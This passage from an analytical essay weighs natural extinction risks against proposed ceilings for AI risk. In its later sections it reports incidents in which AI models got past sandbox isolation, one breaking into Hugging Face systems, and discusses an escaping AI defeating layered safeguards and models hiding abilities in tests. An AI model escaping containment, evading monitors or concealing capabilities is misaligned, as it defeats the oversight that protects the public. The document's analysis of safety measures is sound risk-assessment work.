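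Ord's total for natural risk comes from a table in *The Precipice*. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in a million for asteroids and comets, one in 10,000 for supervolcanoes and one in a billion for exploding stars. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he says that the book's main text gives scientists' figures where they exist, while the table gives his own subjective estimates. A reader could therefore accept all the science in the book and still disagree with the table's estimates.

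### How often large asteroids hit

The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago was about 10 kilometres across. *When to worry about an asteroid impact* (Mehta and Stahl, 2022) estimates that objects of 5 to 15 kilometres hit the Earth about once every hundred million years. Ord uses a similar rate for asteroids of at least 10 kilometres: one in 1.5 million per century, or once every 150 million years.

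Researchers can estimate such a rate by counting the craters of a given size on a surface of known age and using a model of the impact to work out how large the asteroids were. They prefer the Moon, because oceans, erosion and geological activity have hidden or destroyed most of the Earth's craters. But large craters are rare even there. *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact* (Salotti, 2022) lists only one from the past 200 million years that matches a 10-kilometre asteroid, the 86-kilometre crater Tycho. The Earth has about 13 times the Moon's surface area, so scaling up from Tycho alone would give one such impact on Earth every 15 million years. That estimate may be too high, because Tycho could have been a chance event. If the Earth's true rate is one in 100 million years, the Moon still had about a 14% chance of at least one such impact in those 200 million years.

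The other method is to count the asteroids themselves. Astronomers estimate how many near-Earth asteroids there are of each size, then calculate how often objects on such orbits hit the Earth. Salotti cites a formula for the number of near-Earth asteroids wider than D kilometres:

N = 1148 × D^(−2.354)

For 10 kilometres the formula gives five, and astronomers know of four. The largest, Ganymed, is 35 kilometres across.

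### Whether an impact would kill everyone

Most of the danger from the impact of a 10-kilometre asteroid comes from dust, which would spread through the atmosphere around the world, block sunlight and shorten growing seasons. The impact 66 million years ago wiped out roughly 80% of all species. Unlike those species, humans could store food or grow it under lamps, and Ord considers it unclear how likely we would be to die out. Salotti believes people could still find safe places on Earth.

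For that reason, Salotti studies asteroids and comets about 100 kilometres across, which have roughly 1,000 times the mass of those 10 kilometres across. An impact of that size would boil the top 200 metres of the oceans and surround the planet with hot rock vapour. Salotti's three long-run estimates range from 0.03 to 0.37 such impacts per billion years. Two come from crater counts and one from extending a curve for smaller asteroids.

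The curve gives one impact in 30 billion years, or a one in 300 million chance per century. This is a long-run average, although Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, presents it as Salotti's odds of an extinction-level hit in the next century. Salotti's estimate for the next century is far lower. No near-Earth asteroid today is close to 100 kilometres wide, and an asteroid that size would usually take millions of years to move into a dangerous orbit. People would probably have centuries of warning, which Salotti thinks is enough time to settle Mars.

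Giant comets would give much less warning. Salotti estimates that about 1.5 of them have orbits that cross the Earth's, that each returns about every 165,000 years, and that each visit carries a 2.4-in-a-billion chance of a collision. The chance of an impact in the next century is then

1.5 × (100 ÷ 165,000) × 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹²

People would have at most about six years to build underground shelters and would then have to live in them for decades or longer. Salotti considers extinction very likely but not certain, and uses the same figure, 2.2 × 10⁻¹², for the extinction risk. That figure could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100.

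Ord's estimate of one in a million per century is about 450,000 times higher, largely because he includes smaller objects and collapses from which humanity never recovers. Known asteroids of 10 kilometres or more can't account for it, since he puts their chance of hitting this century at no more than one in 150 million. Comets of that size might, because Ord thinks they hit about as often as asteroids do in an average century, and astronomers can't track most of them in advance. He also gives a one in 120,000 chance that an asteroid wider than one kilometre hits this century. These asteroids could account for his whole estimate if about 12% of such impacts ended in existential catastrophe, but nobody has the data to calculate that percentage.

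### Surveys and deflection in 2026

In 1998, when the US Congress ordered NASA to search for asteroids wider than one kilometre, astronomers knew of about 200, some 20% of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874, with an estimated 50 left to find, so the search is about 95% complete. A team led by Oscar Fuentes-Muñoz at the University of Colorado Boulder calculated the paths of the known ones and found that none is likely to hit Earth within the next thousand years, according to *A new study suggests we’re safe from big impacts* (2023).

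The long-run impact rate gives the risk for an average century, but asteroid surveys show what is likely in this one, and they have lowered the estimated risk. Ord estimates that they have lowered it by a factor of at least 100 for asteroids 10 kilometres or more across.

Astronomers have made less progress with smaller asteroids. By August 2025 they had found 11,373 wider than 140 metres, and NASA estimated that another 14,000 remained. NASA is building an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to look for them. Funding constraints raised the telescope's expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028, according to NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). NASA was still assembling and testing the spacecraft in 2026, and NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) gives September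 2027 as the earliest launch date. Jones (2026) reports in *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids* that China is also planning a warning system, which would include spacecraft to watch for asteroids coming from the direction of the Sun. These projects could save cities, but they will barely change the extinction risk, because a 140-metre asteroid can't threaten the whole species.

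Deflection has also worked only on a small scale. In September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos. DART was the first mission to show that people can change an asteroid's path, according to ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026). The European probe Hera has now reached the pair to study the results. The European Space Agency scheduled the release of Hera's first close-up pictures for 25 November 2026 (Tingley, *Europe unveils 1st close-up views of asteroid Dimorphos after NASA's DART impact*, 2026).

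Dimorphos is about 160 metres wide. A 10-kilometre asteroid has roughly 250,000 times its volume, and Wiblin and colleagues note that no deflection method proposed so far would work on an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction. For now, protection against the largest asteroids means finding them early. That helps much less with comets, which arrive quickly from the outer solar system. Ord suggests that studying comets may now be more important than further work on asteroids.

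### Supervolcanoes

A supervolcanic eruption releases more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of molten rock. Ord puts the chance at one in 200 per century, or one in 20,000 per year, and another common estimate is one in 17,000 per year. The last such eruption was in New Zealand about 26,000 years ago. The rate is less certain for eruptions as large as Toba's, in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago. Rougier and colleagues (2018) estimate that these happen between once in 60,000 years and once in 6 million years.

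The main danger from a supervolcano is again cold. Sulphur from the eruption forms droplets high in the atmosphere that reflect sunlight, and harvests fail. Researchers once thought the Toba eruption had nearly wiped out humanity, because human DNA seemed to show a sharp fall in population at about the same time. Closer study showed that the dates didn't quite match, and many researchers now doubt that the eruption was so destructive. Estimates of the cooling it caused range from 0.8 to 18 degrees Celsius, with the best ones around 1 or 2 degrees.

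Ord's risk of one in 10,000 per century is a fiftieth of his eruption rate, so he is in effect assuming that about 2% of supervolcanic eruptions would cause an existential catastrophe. The past gives only weak support for a figure that precise. At his rate, humans have lived through about ten such eruptions in 200,000 years. If each had carried a 20% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving all ten would have been about 11%. A chance much above 20% per eruption is therefore hard to believe, but humans would probably have survived all ten whether the chance was 2% or one in a million.

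Extinction accounts for only part of the 2%. Ord later said in an online discussion that he had assumed direct extinction and the collapse of civilization contribute about equally to the existential risk from eruptions. That would put the risk of direct extinction at about one in 20,000 per century, or one in 2 million per year.

An estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum is about 15 million times lower than that. It draws on climate simulations by McGraw and colleagues (2024), who concluded that volcanic cooling is unlikely to exceed 1.5 degrees, however much sulphur an eruption releases. More sulphur makes larger droplets, which reflect less sunlight for their mass and fall out of the air sooner. The forum estimate multiplies three numbers:

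0.0025 × 1/74,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per year

The first is the chance that even the most pessimistic droplet sizes in the simulations are too optimistic, which would allow a very large eruption to cool the planet by at least 5 degrees. The second is the yearly chance of an eruption worse than Toba's, based on the 74,000 years since that eruption. The third is the chance that 5 degrees of cooling, enough to bring back the temperatures of the last ice age, would kill everyone.

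The third number, one in a million, is the hardest to defend. The author chose it because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. But that lifespan gives the chance that a species dies out in an ordinary year, so using it here assumes that a year of failed harvests and ice-age cold is no more dangerous than any other.

A volcanologist who replied to the post agreed that an eruption is extremely unlikely to cause extinction by itself, but objected to deriving a single probability from one new study. Scientists understand droplet size poorly, and tree rings suggest that an eruption around the year 540 cooled northern summers by more than 1.5 degrees. The volcanologist also thought the estimate left out how governments would react, for example by banning food exports or going to war.

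As with the theoretical estimate for strangelets at RHIC, the chance that the method is wrong matters more than the figure. Someone who is 99% sure of the forum figure but gives a 1% chance that the risk is one in a million per year should put the overall risk at about one in 100 million per year, roughly 300,000 times the forum figure. The author answered a similar objection to an estimate for nuclear war by saying that the one-in-a-million factor already allowed for errors in the model, but that factor has the least evidence behind it.

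### Exploding stars

If a star exploded as a supernova within about 30 light years of the Earth, its radiation would produce nitrogen oxides in the atmosphere, which would destroy much of the ozone layer. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground and harm people, crops and other living things. No star that close appears to be near exploding.

Gamma-ray bursts could do the same damage from farther away. They come from a rare type of supernova or from collisions between neutron stars, the dense remains of dead stars. A burst releases about as much energy as an ordinary supernova but concentrates it in two narrow beams. By the inverse-square law, beams that cover a hundredth as much sky reach ten times as far and endanger ten times the volume of space, although Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the width of the beams doesn't change this volume. Ord is still right that the width matters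 little for the estimated risk, because although narrower beams mean that more bursts go unseen, those bursts also miss the Earth.

Astronomers estimate the chance of an explosion that would destroy 30% of the ozone layer at about one in 5 million per century for supernovae and one in 2.5 million for gamma-ray bursts. The combined chance is about one in 1.7 million per century, close to the rate for 10-kilometre asteroids. Ord's estimate of the extinction risk is 600 times lower, at one in a billion per century, partly because astronomers see no likely candidates nearby. He also doubts that the damage would kill everyone, because people could stay indoors or wear protective suits, and some tractors already drive themselves. If every such explosion killed everyone and astronomers knew nothing about the nearby stars, the risk would be more than half of his figure for asteroids and comets.

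### The estimates side by side

The table converts these figures to yearly rates. Some cover only the event itself, regardless of how well people would survive it.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Outcome covered |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid of about 10 km, long-run average | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 150 million | impact |
| Asteroid of 10 km or more, coming century | at most 1 in 15 billion | impact |
| Asteroid of about 100 km, long-run average | 1 in 2.7 billion to 1 in 33 billion | impact |
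| Comet of about 100 km, coming century | 1 in 45 trillion (2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴) | extinction |
| Ord, asteroids and comets | 1 in 100 million | existential catastrophe |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 20,000 | eruption |
| Ord, supervolcanoes | 1 in a million | existential catastrophe |
| Effective Altruism Forum, supervolcanoes | 1 in 30 trillion (3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴) | extinction |
| Explosion that destroys 30% of the ozone layer | 1 in 170 million | explosion |
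| Ord, exploding stars | 1 in 100 billion | existential catastrophe |
| Ord, all natural causes | 1 in a million | existential catastrophe |

The forum author also uses the comet figure as the estimate for asteroids and comets together, which assumes that smaller objects pose no extinction risk. If 10-kilometre comets hit once in 150 million years and just one such impact in 1,000 killed everyone, the risk would be about 300 times higher than that estimate.

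### Volcanoes supply almost all of the total

Ord's three estimates add up to about 1.01 in 10,000 per century, and supervolcanoes make up 99% of that. Without them, the natural risk would be about one in a million per century, or one in 100 million per year. A ceiling based on asteroids and comets alone is therefore about 100 times stricter than one based on all natural hazards, and it equals the limit Russell gave in court.

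One in 100 million is roughly the yearly chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth, averaged over millions of years, whether or not the impact would kill everyone. It is also Ord's estimate of the present yearly risk from asteroids and comets of every size. The two figures match by coincidence, and new surveys would change only Ord's estimate.

Ord's total depends mainly on his figure for supervolcanoes. If that figure is ten times too high, the natural total falls to about one in 9 million per year, and if it is 100 times too high, to about one in 50 million. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* argues that estimates like these may be wrong by several powers of ten. A commenter on the post points out that Ord's margin of error, a factor of three, is roughly the largest error that rounding to the nearest power of ten can cause.

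Stern, a data scientist, distinguishes between ranking risks correctly and giving each one the right probability. He sees no basis for thinking that Ord's probabilities are accurate, though they may still be useful as a ranking. A ranking may be enough for someone deciding whether to work on AI or on volcanoes. But if natural extinction risk is used as a ceiling for AI, its probability needs to be accurate, because regulators would compare the risk from AI with that number.

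The total also depends on what counts as natural. Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at one in 10,000 per century, the same as for supervolcanoes, but leaves it out of the natural total because modern society has changed how diseases spread. Including it would double the total to about one in 500,000 per year.

The forum's two figures would have a much larger effect. Together they total about one in 18 trillion per year, so a ceiling set there would allow AI to cause one expected death about every 2,000 years, while a ceiling at Ord's total would allow about 8,300 every year. Both are meant to estimate the danger from nature, and they differ mainly because of different judgements about who would survive.

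### When defences improve

A limit that follows the current natural risk falls whenever people protect themselves better against natural disasters. If governments stored enough food to cut the risk from supervolcanoes to a tenth of Ord's estimate, for example, the limit would drop from one in a million to about one in 9 million per year. An AI industry whose risk equalled the old limit would then exceed the new one by a factor of about nine, even though its systems had become no more dangerous.

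Evidence of a greater natural risk would raise the limit. If astronomers discovered a large comet with a 1% chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone within a century, the natural risk would rise to about one in 10,000 per year. Under the limit, AI developers could then add about 100 times as much risk as before, just when humanity was in more danger. They would also have a reason, though probably a weak one, to prefer that governments spend less on telescopes and food stores.

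Some attempts to reduce natural risk could increase it. Wiblin mentioned a proposal to stop a supervolcano from erupting by piling a mountain on top of it, which might make the eruption worse. Ord worried that the risk is already so low that a small chance of increasing it could outweigh the benefit.

Regulators could keep the limit stable by using long-run rates, such as the average frequency of 10-kilometre impacts over millions of years. New surveys would then change the limit only by improving estimates of that average. But the limit would reflect a danger that people have already reduced, and regulators would have to explain why that danger should still count in AI's favour. They would also still have to choose q, which for supervolcanoes is the share of eruptions that would kill everyone.

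## Applying a ceiling of one in a million per year to AI development

Suppose a regulator sets the ceiling at one in a million per year, roughly Ord's total for all natural causes, and applies it to the whole AI industry. If the industry has five developers, each making four major releases a year, and the regulator divides the allowance equally among the 20 releases, each may carry an extinction risk of no more than one in 20 million. That is still about 415 expected deaths per release.

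Dividing the ceiling among releases works whether or not they share the same weaknesses. The chance that at least one of several disasters happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so 20 releases that each carry a risk of one in 20 million can't carry a total risk of more than one in a million. If all 20 would fail for the same reason, the total risk is lower and the regulator has been stricter than necessary.

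Under equal shares, though, a modest update would get the same allowance as a far more capable new system. A sixth developer would cut each model's share to one in 24 million, even though the other developers' systems had become no more dangerous. Models also stay in use after release. If each one poses the same risk every year for three years, 60 models share the allowance at any time, and each may pose a yearly risk of only one in 60 million. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't withdraw the model.

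Some of the danger also comes before release. In July 2026, a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release got past the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). A regulator would therefore have to reserve part of the allowance for training and internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet EU and Californian law, applies its risk assessments to publicly released models but only "in some cases" to internal use.

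### How small allowances add up

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) warns against giving each new model the full allowance. He draws on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI that person's "Faust parameter". Aaronson put his own at 2% for AI development as a whole, partly because he hopes that AI would save humanity from other dangers. If OpenAI treated 2% as acceptable for one model, it could claim another 2% for the next, and so could its rivals. Häggström calculates that after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. The chance of surviving n releases is 0.98 to the power n, which falls below one half at the 35th release. The industry in the example would reach that point in 21 months.

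The same mistake with the natural ceiling would allow each of the 20 releases a risk of one in a million. The industry's total risk could then reach one in 50,000 per year, 20 times the limit, even though every company could truthfully report that its models complied.

Häggström's calculation assumes that each release carries an independent risk. If the 2% instead reflects uncertainty about whether a particular theory of AI danger is true, surviving the first few releases would be evidence against that theory, and later releases would seem safer. But that evidence is weak if each model can do things that earlier models couldn't.

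Even an industry that never exceeded the ceiling would change humanity's prospects considerably. At a constant yearly rate h, a species survives for 1/h years on average. With a natural rate of one in a million, that is a million years. If AI adds exactly the same rate again, the average falls to

1 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.000001) = 500,000 years

so AI would halve humanity's expected survival time. The chance of extinction over a century would double from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000.

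The comparison with asteroids is not specific to AI, so companies that engineer viruses or alter the climate could claim the same allowance for their industries. If k technologies each add the natural rate, the total is k + 1 times the natural rate. With four such technologies, the average survival time falls to 200,000 years, about as long as *Homo sapiens* has already existed. A regulator could avoid this by making all human-made risks share one allowance, but existing dangers such as nuclear war may already have used it up.

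The loss is greater if the ceiling is higher than the true natural rate. If the true rate is one in 100 million per year, humanity could expect to last 100 million years without AI and about 990,000 years with an AI industry that adds as much risk as the ceiling allows.

### A risk taken only once

These calculations assume that the danger is the same every year, but much of the danger from AI may be a transition risk, which humanity faces once, when developers first build a superintelligent system. Suppose again that this transition carries a 1% chance of extinction. At one in a million per year, natural risks would take about 10,000 years to add up to the same chance.

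Whether the project complies therefore depends on the averaging period. The risk is 10,000 times the ceiling when averaged over one year, but roughly equal to it over 10,000 years. A developer could argue for a still longer period because the transition happens only once in the history of the species, but the ceiling would then offer little protection. Averaged over a million years, even a 50% chance of extinction comes to about one in 1.4 million per year, which is within the limit.

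A regulator could instead fix the period in advance. The table compares three imaginary programmes against three limits: one in a million in any year, one in 100,000 in any ten consecutive years, and one in 100,000 for the whole transition, however long it lasts.

| Programme | Limit per year | Limit per decade | Limit per transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk in a single year | 10,000 times over | 1,000 times over | 1,000 times over |
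| 1 in 100,000 in one year, then nothing | 10 times over | at the limit | at the limit |
| 1 in a million every year for 30 years | at the limit | at the limit | 3 times over |

All three limits forbid the 1% risk by a wide margin, so the choice between them matters only for much safer programmes. The yearly limit is the strictest on short periods of high risk. It also gives developers a reason to spread a dangerous project over several years, which helps only if they use the time to make it safer. The limit per decade doesn't reward this delay, but it lets developers use ten years' allowance at once. It also has to cover any ten consecutive years, because under calendar decades a developer could use one full allowance in December 2029 and another in January 2030.

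Of the three limits, only the one per transition restricts the total risk. It fits the danger best but is the hardest to write into law, because someone has to decide when the transition starts and ends, and whether five companies that separately build superintelligent AI count as one transition or five. Advanced AI would still exist after the transition, so a yearly limit would then have to replace this one.

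The natural extinction rate also doesn't determine how much total risk to allow for a transition. The figure in the table allows ten years' worth of natural risk, but one year's worth or a century's would be just as natural a choice. A century's worth, one in 10,000, is roughly the natural extinction risk a person faces over a long lifetime. That limit has at least some connection to the people who would be taking the risk, though it allows about 830,000 expected deaths.

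McAleese suggests that one could call the problem of controlling AI solved when the transition risk falls to a level such as one in 1,000, which is "near zero" by the standards of that debate. At the ceiling of one in a million per year, that much risk would take about 1,000 years to accumulate.

McAleese also uses the natural rate to estimate the risk of delaying AI. In 2022 McAleese guessed that a superintelligent AI built immediately would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. A year's delay also exposes humanity to another year of natural hazards, which adds a risk of about one in a million, so it would remove 10,000 times as much risk as it adds. If nature were the only other danger, waiting would remain worthwhile until an extra year of research lowered the risk from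 AI by less than one in a million. McAleese notes that waiting also leaves people exposed to other new technologies, such as synthetic biology, so delay may add much more risk than the natural rate alone. Although McAleese's figures for AI are guesses, this reasoning improves on the ceiling because it compares two risks that people actually have to trade against each other and doesn't require choosing an averaging period.

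### Showing that AI complies

A regulator who has settled all this still has to find out whether the industry is under the limit. The survival formula that put a bound on natural risk shows how little a safe record can prove. To be 90% confident that a yearly rate is below h, one needs a record of ln(10)/h years without a catastrophe. For a ceiling of one in a million, this is

2.3 ÷ 0.000001 = 2.3 million years

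or 46 million releases at one in 20 million each. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The four years since then rule out, with the same confidence, only a yearly chance of extinction above about 44%.

Aviation engineers face a similar problem, because nobody could test an aircraft for the 2.3 billion hours needed to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. They can instead install three independent systems, any one of which can keep the aircraft flying, and test each for 2,300 hours. If none fails, there is good evidence that each fails less than once in 1,000 hours, and the chance that all three fail in the same hour is then about one in a billion. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this style of reasoning to the nuclear and aerospace industries. The first large study of its kind was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which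 broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the results.

AI developers also use layers of protection. OpenAI trains its models to behave as intended, runs them in isolated environments, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what the models do. If each layer failed independently one time in 32, all four would fail together about one time in a million.

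An incident on 20 September 2026 shows both the value and the limits of this approach. 日本時事新聞 reports that an OpenAI model in training found a badly configured part of its isolated environment and used it to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. The isolation failed, but the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes. A person began to check three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after 2.5 hours. The company now has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

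Multiplying the four probabilities is valid only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. Unlike an engine, a capable AI system trying to escape might look for a way past the isolation and the monitoring at once. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that a single cause defeats every layer, the total risk of failure is at least one in 1,000, however rarely each layer fails by itself.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that the classical method is hard to apply to general-purpose AI. The method works when engineers can list in advance most of the ways a machine may fail, but general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and its mistakes can look like correct answers. An adapted method exists, but it places risks in broad bands rather than calculating exact probabilities. A regulator is unlikely to be able to tell from a broad band whether a release carries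 a risk of one in 20 million or one in 2 million.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

The case for compliance would therefore depend on an argument, and arguments can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a tiny risk has calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

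P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in 1,000 chance that the catastrophe will happen. The second half of the formula comes to one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the figure in the report. A project with a calculated risk 1,000 times below the ceiling would therefore end up slightly above it.

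Serious flaws aren't rare. Ord and his co-authors cite a study of medical journals which estimated that, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors should be higher. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Ord and his co-authors also distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model applying it to a particular case, and in the calculations. If the theory, the model and the calculations each have a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has only about a 97% chance. Such errors also occur in papers about the end of the world, including the first safety report on the RHIC collider.

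Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, an error could just as well mean that the risk is lower than the report says, but not when the estimate is extremely low. If the report puts the risk at one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, but it could be much higher.

A different objection came from the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had spoken of collider risks below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. At a conference in Oxford, he protested that he could apply Ord's one in 1,000 "to everything", according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Ord replied that the analysis should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence, because people can repair the damage from other experiments.

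Mangano is right that every argument may be flawed, but how much a flaw matters depends on P(X given not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. That chance is negligible for crossing a street or baking bread, since people have done both countless times without causing a catastrophe. Cosmic rays provide a similar though less perfect record for colliders. Anyone who rejects a developer's argument about advanced AI has to fall back on a general opinion of how dangerous the technology is, and those opinions vary enormously.

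The table shows how reliable a safety argument must be to keep the yearly risk under one in a million, assuming the risk is practically zero if the argument is sound.

| Yearly chance of extinction if the argument is flawed | Highest acceptable chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million or less | any |

Hubinger's estimate of the danger matches the first row. Someone who shares it would need a safety argument at least ten times as reliable as the best rate suggested by the retraction study. Someone whose estimate matches the last row doesn't need an argument. A safety argument of ordinary scientific quality can therefore lower an estimate of one in 10,000 to the ceiling, but it can't lower the estimates of the most worried people that far, even if they find no mistake in it.

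A second argument can help. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Even someone in the first row could accept that. But it is hard to ensure that the flaws are unrelated if both arguments come from people with the same training who use the same tests.

### What developers promise now

AI companies don't yet claim to meet any such limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the developers stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. Several quantified the harm but not its likelihood. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds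 of billions of dollars, but it doesn't state what chance of such harm it would accept. xAI uses more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage as its threshold for misuse and has no equivalent for loss of control. Google DeepMind expressly declines to set acceptance criteria for AI that pursues the wrong goals, because it regards its work on that danger as exploratory.

The assessors, from the nonprofit SaferAI, took their criteria from a framework that some of them had helped write, so the companies' low overall scores partly reflect the assessors' own view of good practice. The absence of published probabilities doesn't depend on the scoring. A company could have a private figure, but regulators and the public couldn't hold the company to it.

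Some companies compare their risks with one another's. Stelling and her co-authors found that both OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves to judge their safeguards by marginal risk. Under Anthropic's policy, the company might lower its own requirements if a rival had developed something equally dangerous with weaker protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's model would add only a little risk. Meta promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

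This reasoning is somewhat persuasive for misuse. If a terrorist can already get instructions for a weapon from one chatbot, a second chatbot with the same instructions adds little risk. The reasoning is much less persuasive for loss of control, because each new system that might escape adds another chance of an escape. Under a natural ceiling, a rival's reckless release would use up part of the industry's allowance and leave less for everyone else, whereas under a marginal standard, everyone else could then take more risk.

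OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the acceptable level of risk in words. Under the framework, the company doesn't release a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began to rewrite the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the highest threshold for cyberattacks. The monitoring it introduced at that time uses about 20% extra computing power, so the company is devoting substantial resources to safety even without a numerical target.

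In autumn 2026 OpenAI also introduced safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls them an "aspirational north star" but says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to public release. A model and its safeguards must now pass a review before the model moves from research to use by staff and from there to the public.

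The September guidelines partly address the problem of flawed arguments. According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of a different team looks for flaws in each safety case, assesses the risk separately and writes a dissenting report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Calogero wanted something similar for colliders. But OpenAI's dissenter works for the company and probably shares many of its assumptions, so a regulator couldn't treat the two assessments as independent and multiply their chances of error.

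No published safety case comes near showing a risk as low as one in 20 million. Häggström recalls that OpenAI, in its 2023 report on GPT-4, judged the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without help. OpenAI then called for further research, as did the physicists who studied whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. If "probably" means 95%, the remaining 5% is a million times larger than the release's share of the ceiling. A model that could copy itself wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, but the developer would have to show that the further steps to extinction were extremely unlikely.

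### Using the ceiling to set capability thresholds

Nobody can estimate the risk of a release that precisely, so Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds mainly at an earlier stage. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then model the ways an AI system could cause the harm, and use this risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would be too high without better safeguards. Finally, the company tests its systems for that ability. Most day-to-day decisions depend on these tests, and the acceptable probability of harm is used to justify where the ability thresholds are set.

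In the example, the analysts would start from one in 20 million. Suppose they conclude that, without safeguards, a model able to carry out major cyberattacks by itself would have a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. That ability would then be the capability threshold, and any developer whose model crossed it would need safeguards that reduced the risk by a factor of 2,000.

Koessler and her co-authors argue that stating the acceptable risk makes it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after it has seen the results, and lets society's concerns influence decisions that companies now make alone. In their view, a numerical limit should only inform the choice of capability thresholds, because it relies on uncertain estimates and gives companies an incentive to produce low ones. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit, after weighing the harms against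 the benefits and the cost of safeguards. A ceiling based on natural extinction risk would not take those benefits or costs into account.

Later work suggests the middle step is still missing. Many companies now have capability thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues found that none had shown in advance that its thresholds and safeguards would keep the risk below a stated tolerance. Ziosi and colleagues report that new safety practices in AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it. They describe the open problems but deliberately do not propose solutions.

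Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no agreement on what a good AI risk model looks like. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act requires developers to use "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them. One proposal starts from detailed scenarios and estimates the probability of each. Another uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how one event changes the probability of the next. Analysts can update these networks when new test data arrive. The networks can also represent safeguards that fail together, which simply multiplying their separate failure probabilities can't. But the networks become unwieldy as they grow, and they need probabilities that experts often struggle to estimate reliably.

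Until such methods improve, a regulator who strictly enforced the ceiling would in practice limit how capable AI may become. The easiest safety case to make is that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. If the model really is weak, extinction remains very unlikely even if the argument has a flaw. Developers of stronger models would have to argue from their safeguards or the model's good behaviour, and a flaw in either argument could lead to extinction.

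Even the argument from weakness becomes less reliable as models improve. Häggström points out that tests can cover only a fraction of the situations a model will meet, and that users have kept finding new abilities in models months after release. A sufficiently capable model might also hide its abilities during testing. The developer could then trust the tests only if it already knew the model was honest, which is one of the things the safety case is supposed to establish.

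## Whether a risk nobody chose can set the limit for one that is chosen

When Kent discussed the asteroid test with colleagues, many thoughtful people found it reasonable and just as thoughtful a group, also large, found it entirely irrational. He thought it irrational but wrote that it deserved a more careful discussion than he had given it. The earlier cases don't settle the dispute, because there is no sign that collider laboratories or radiation regulators ever based a limit on a natural rate alone.

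A good case for a natural ceiling on AI has four premises:

1. An added extinction risk no larger than the natural one changes humanity's prospects little.
2. People already live with that much risk and aren't alarmed by it.
3. AI companies can't change the natural rate to suit their interests.
4. Humanity has lasted about 200,000 years at that rate.

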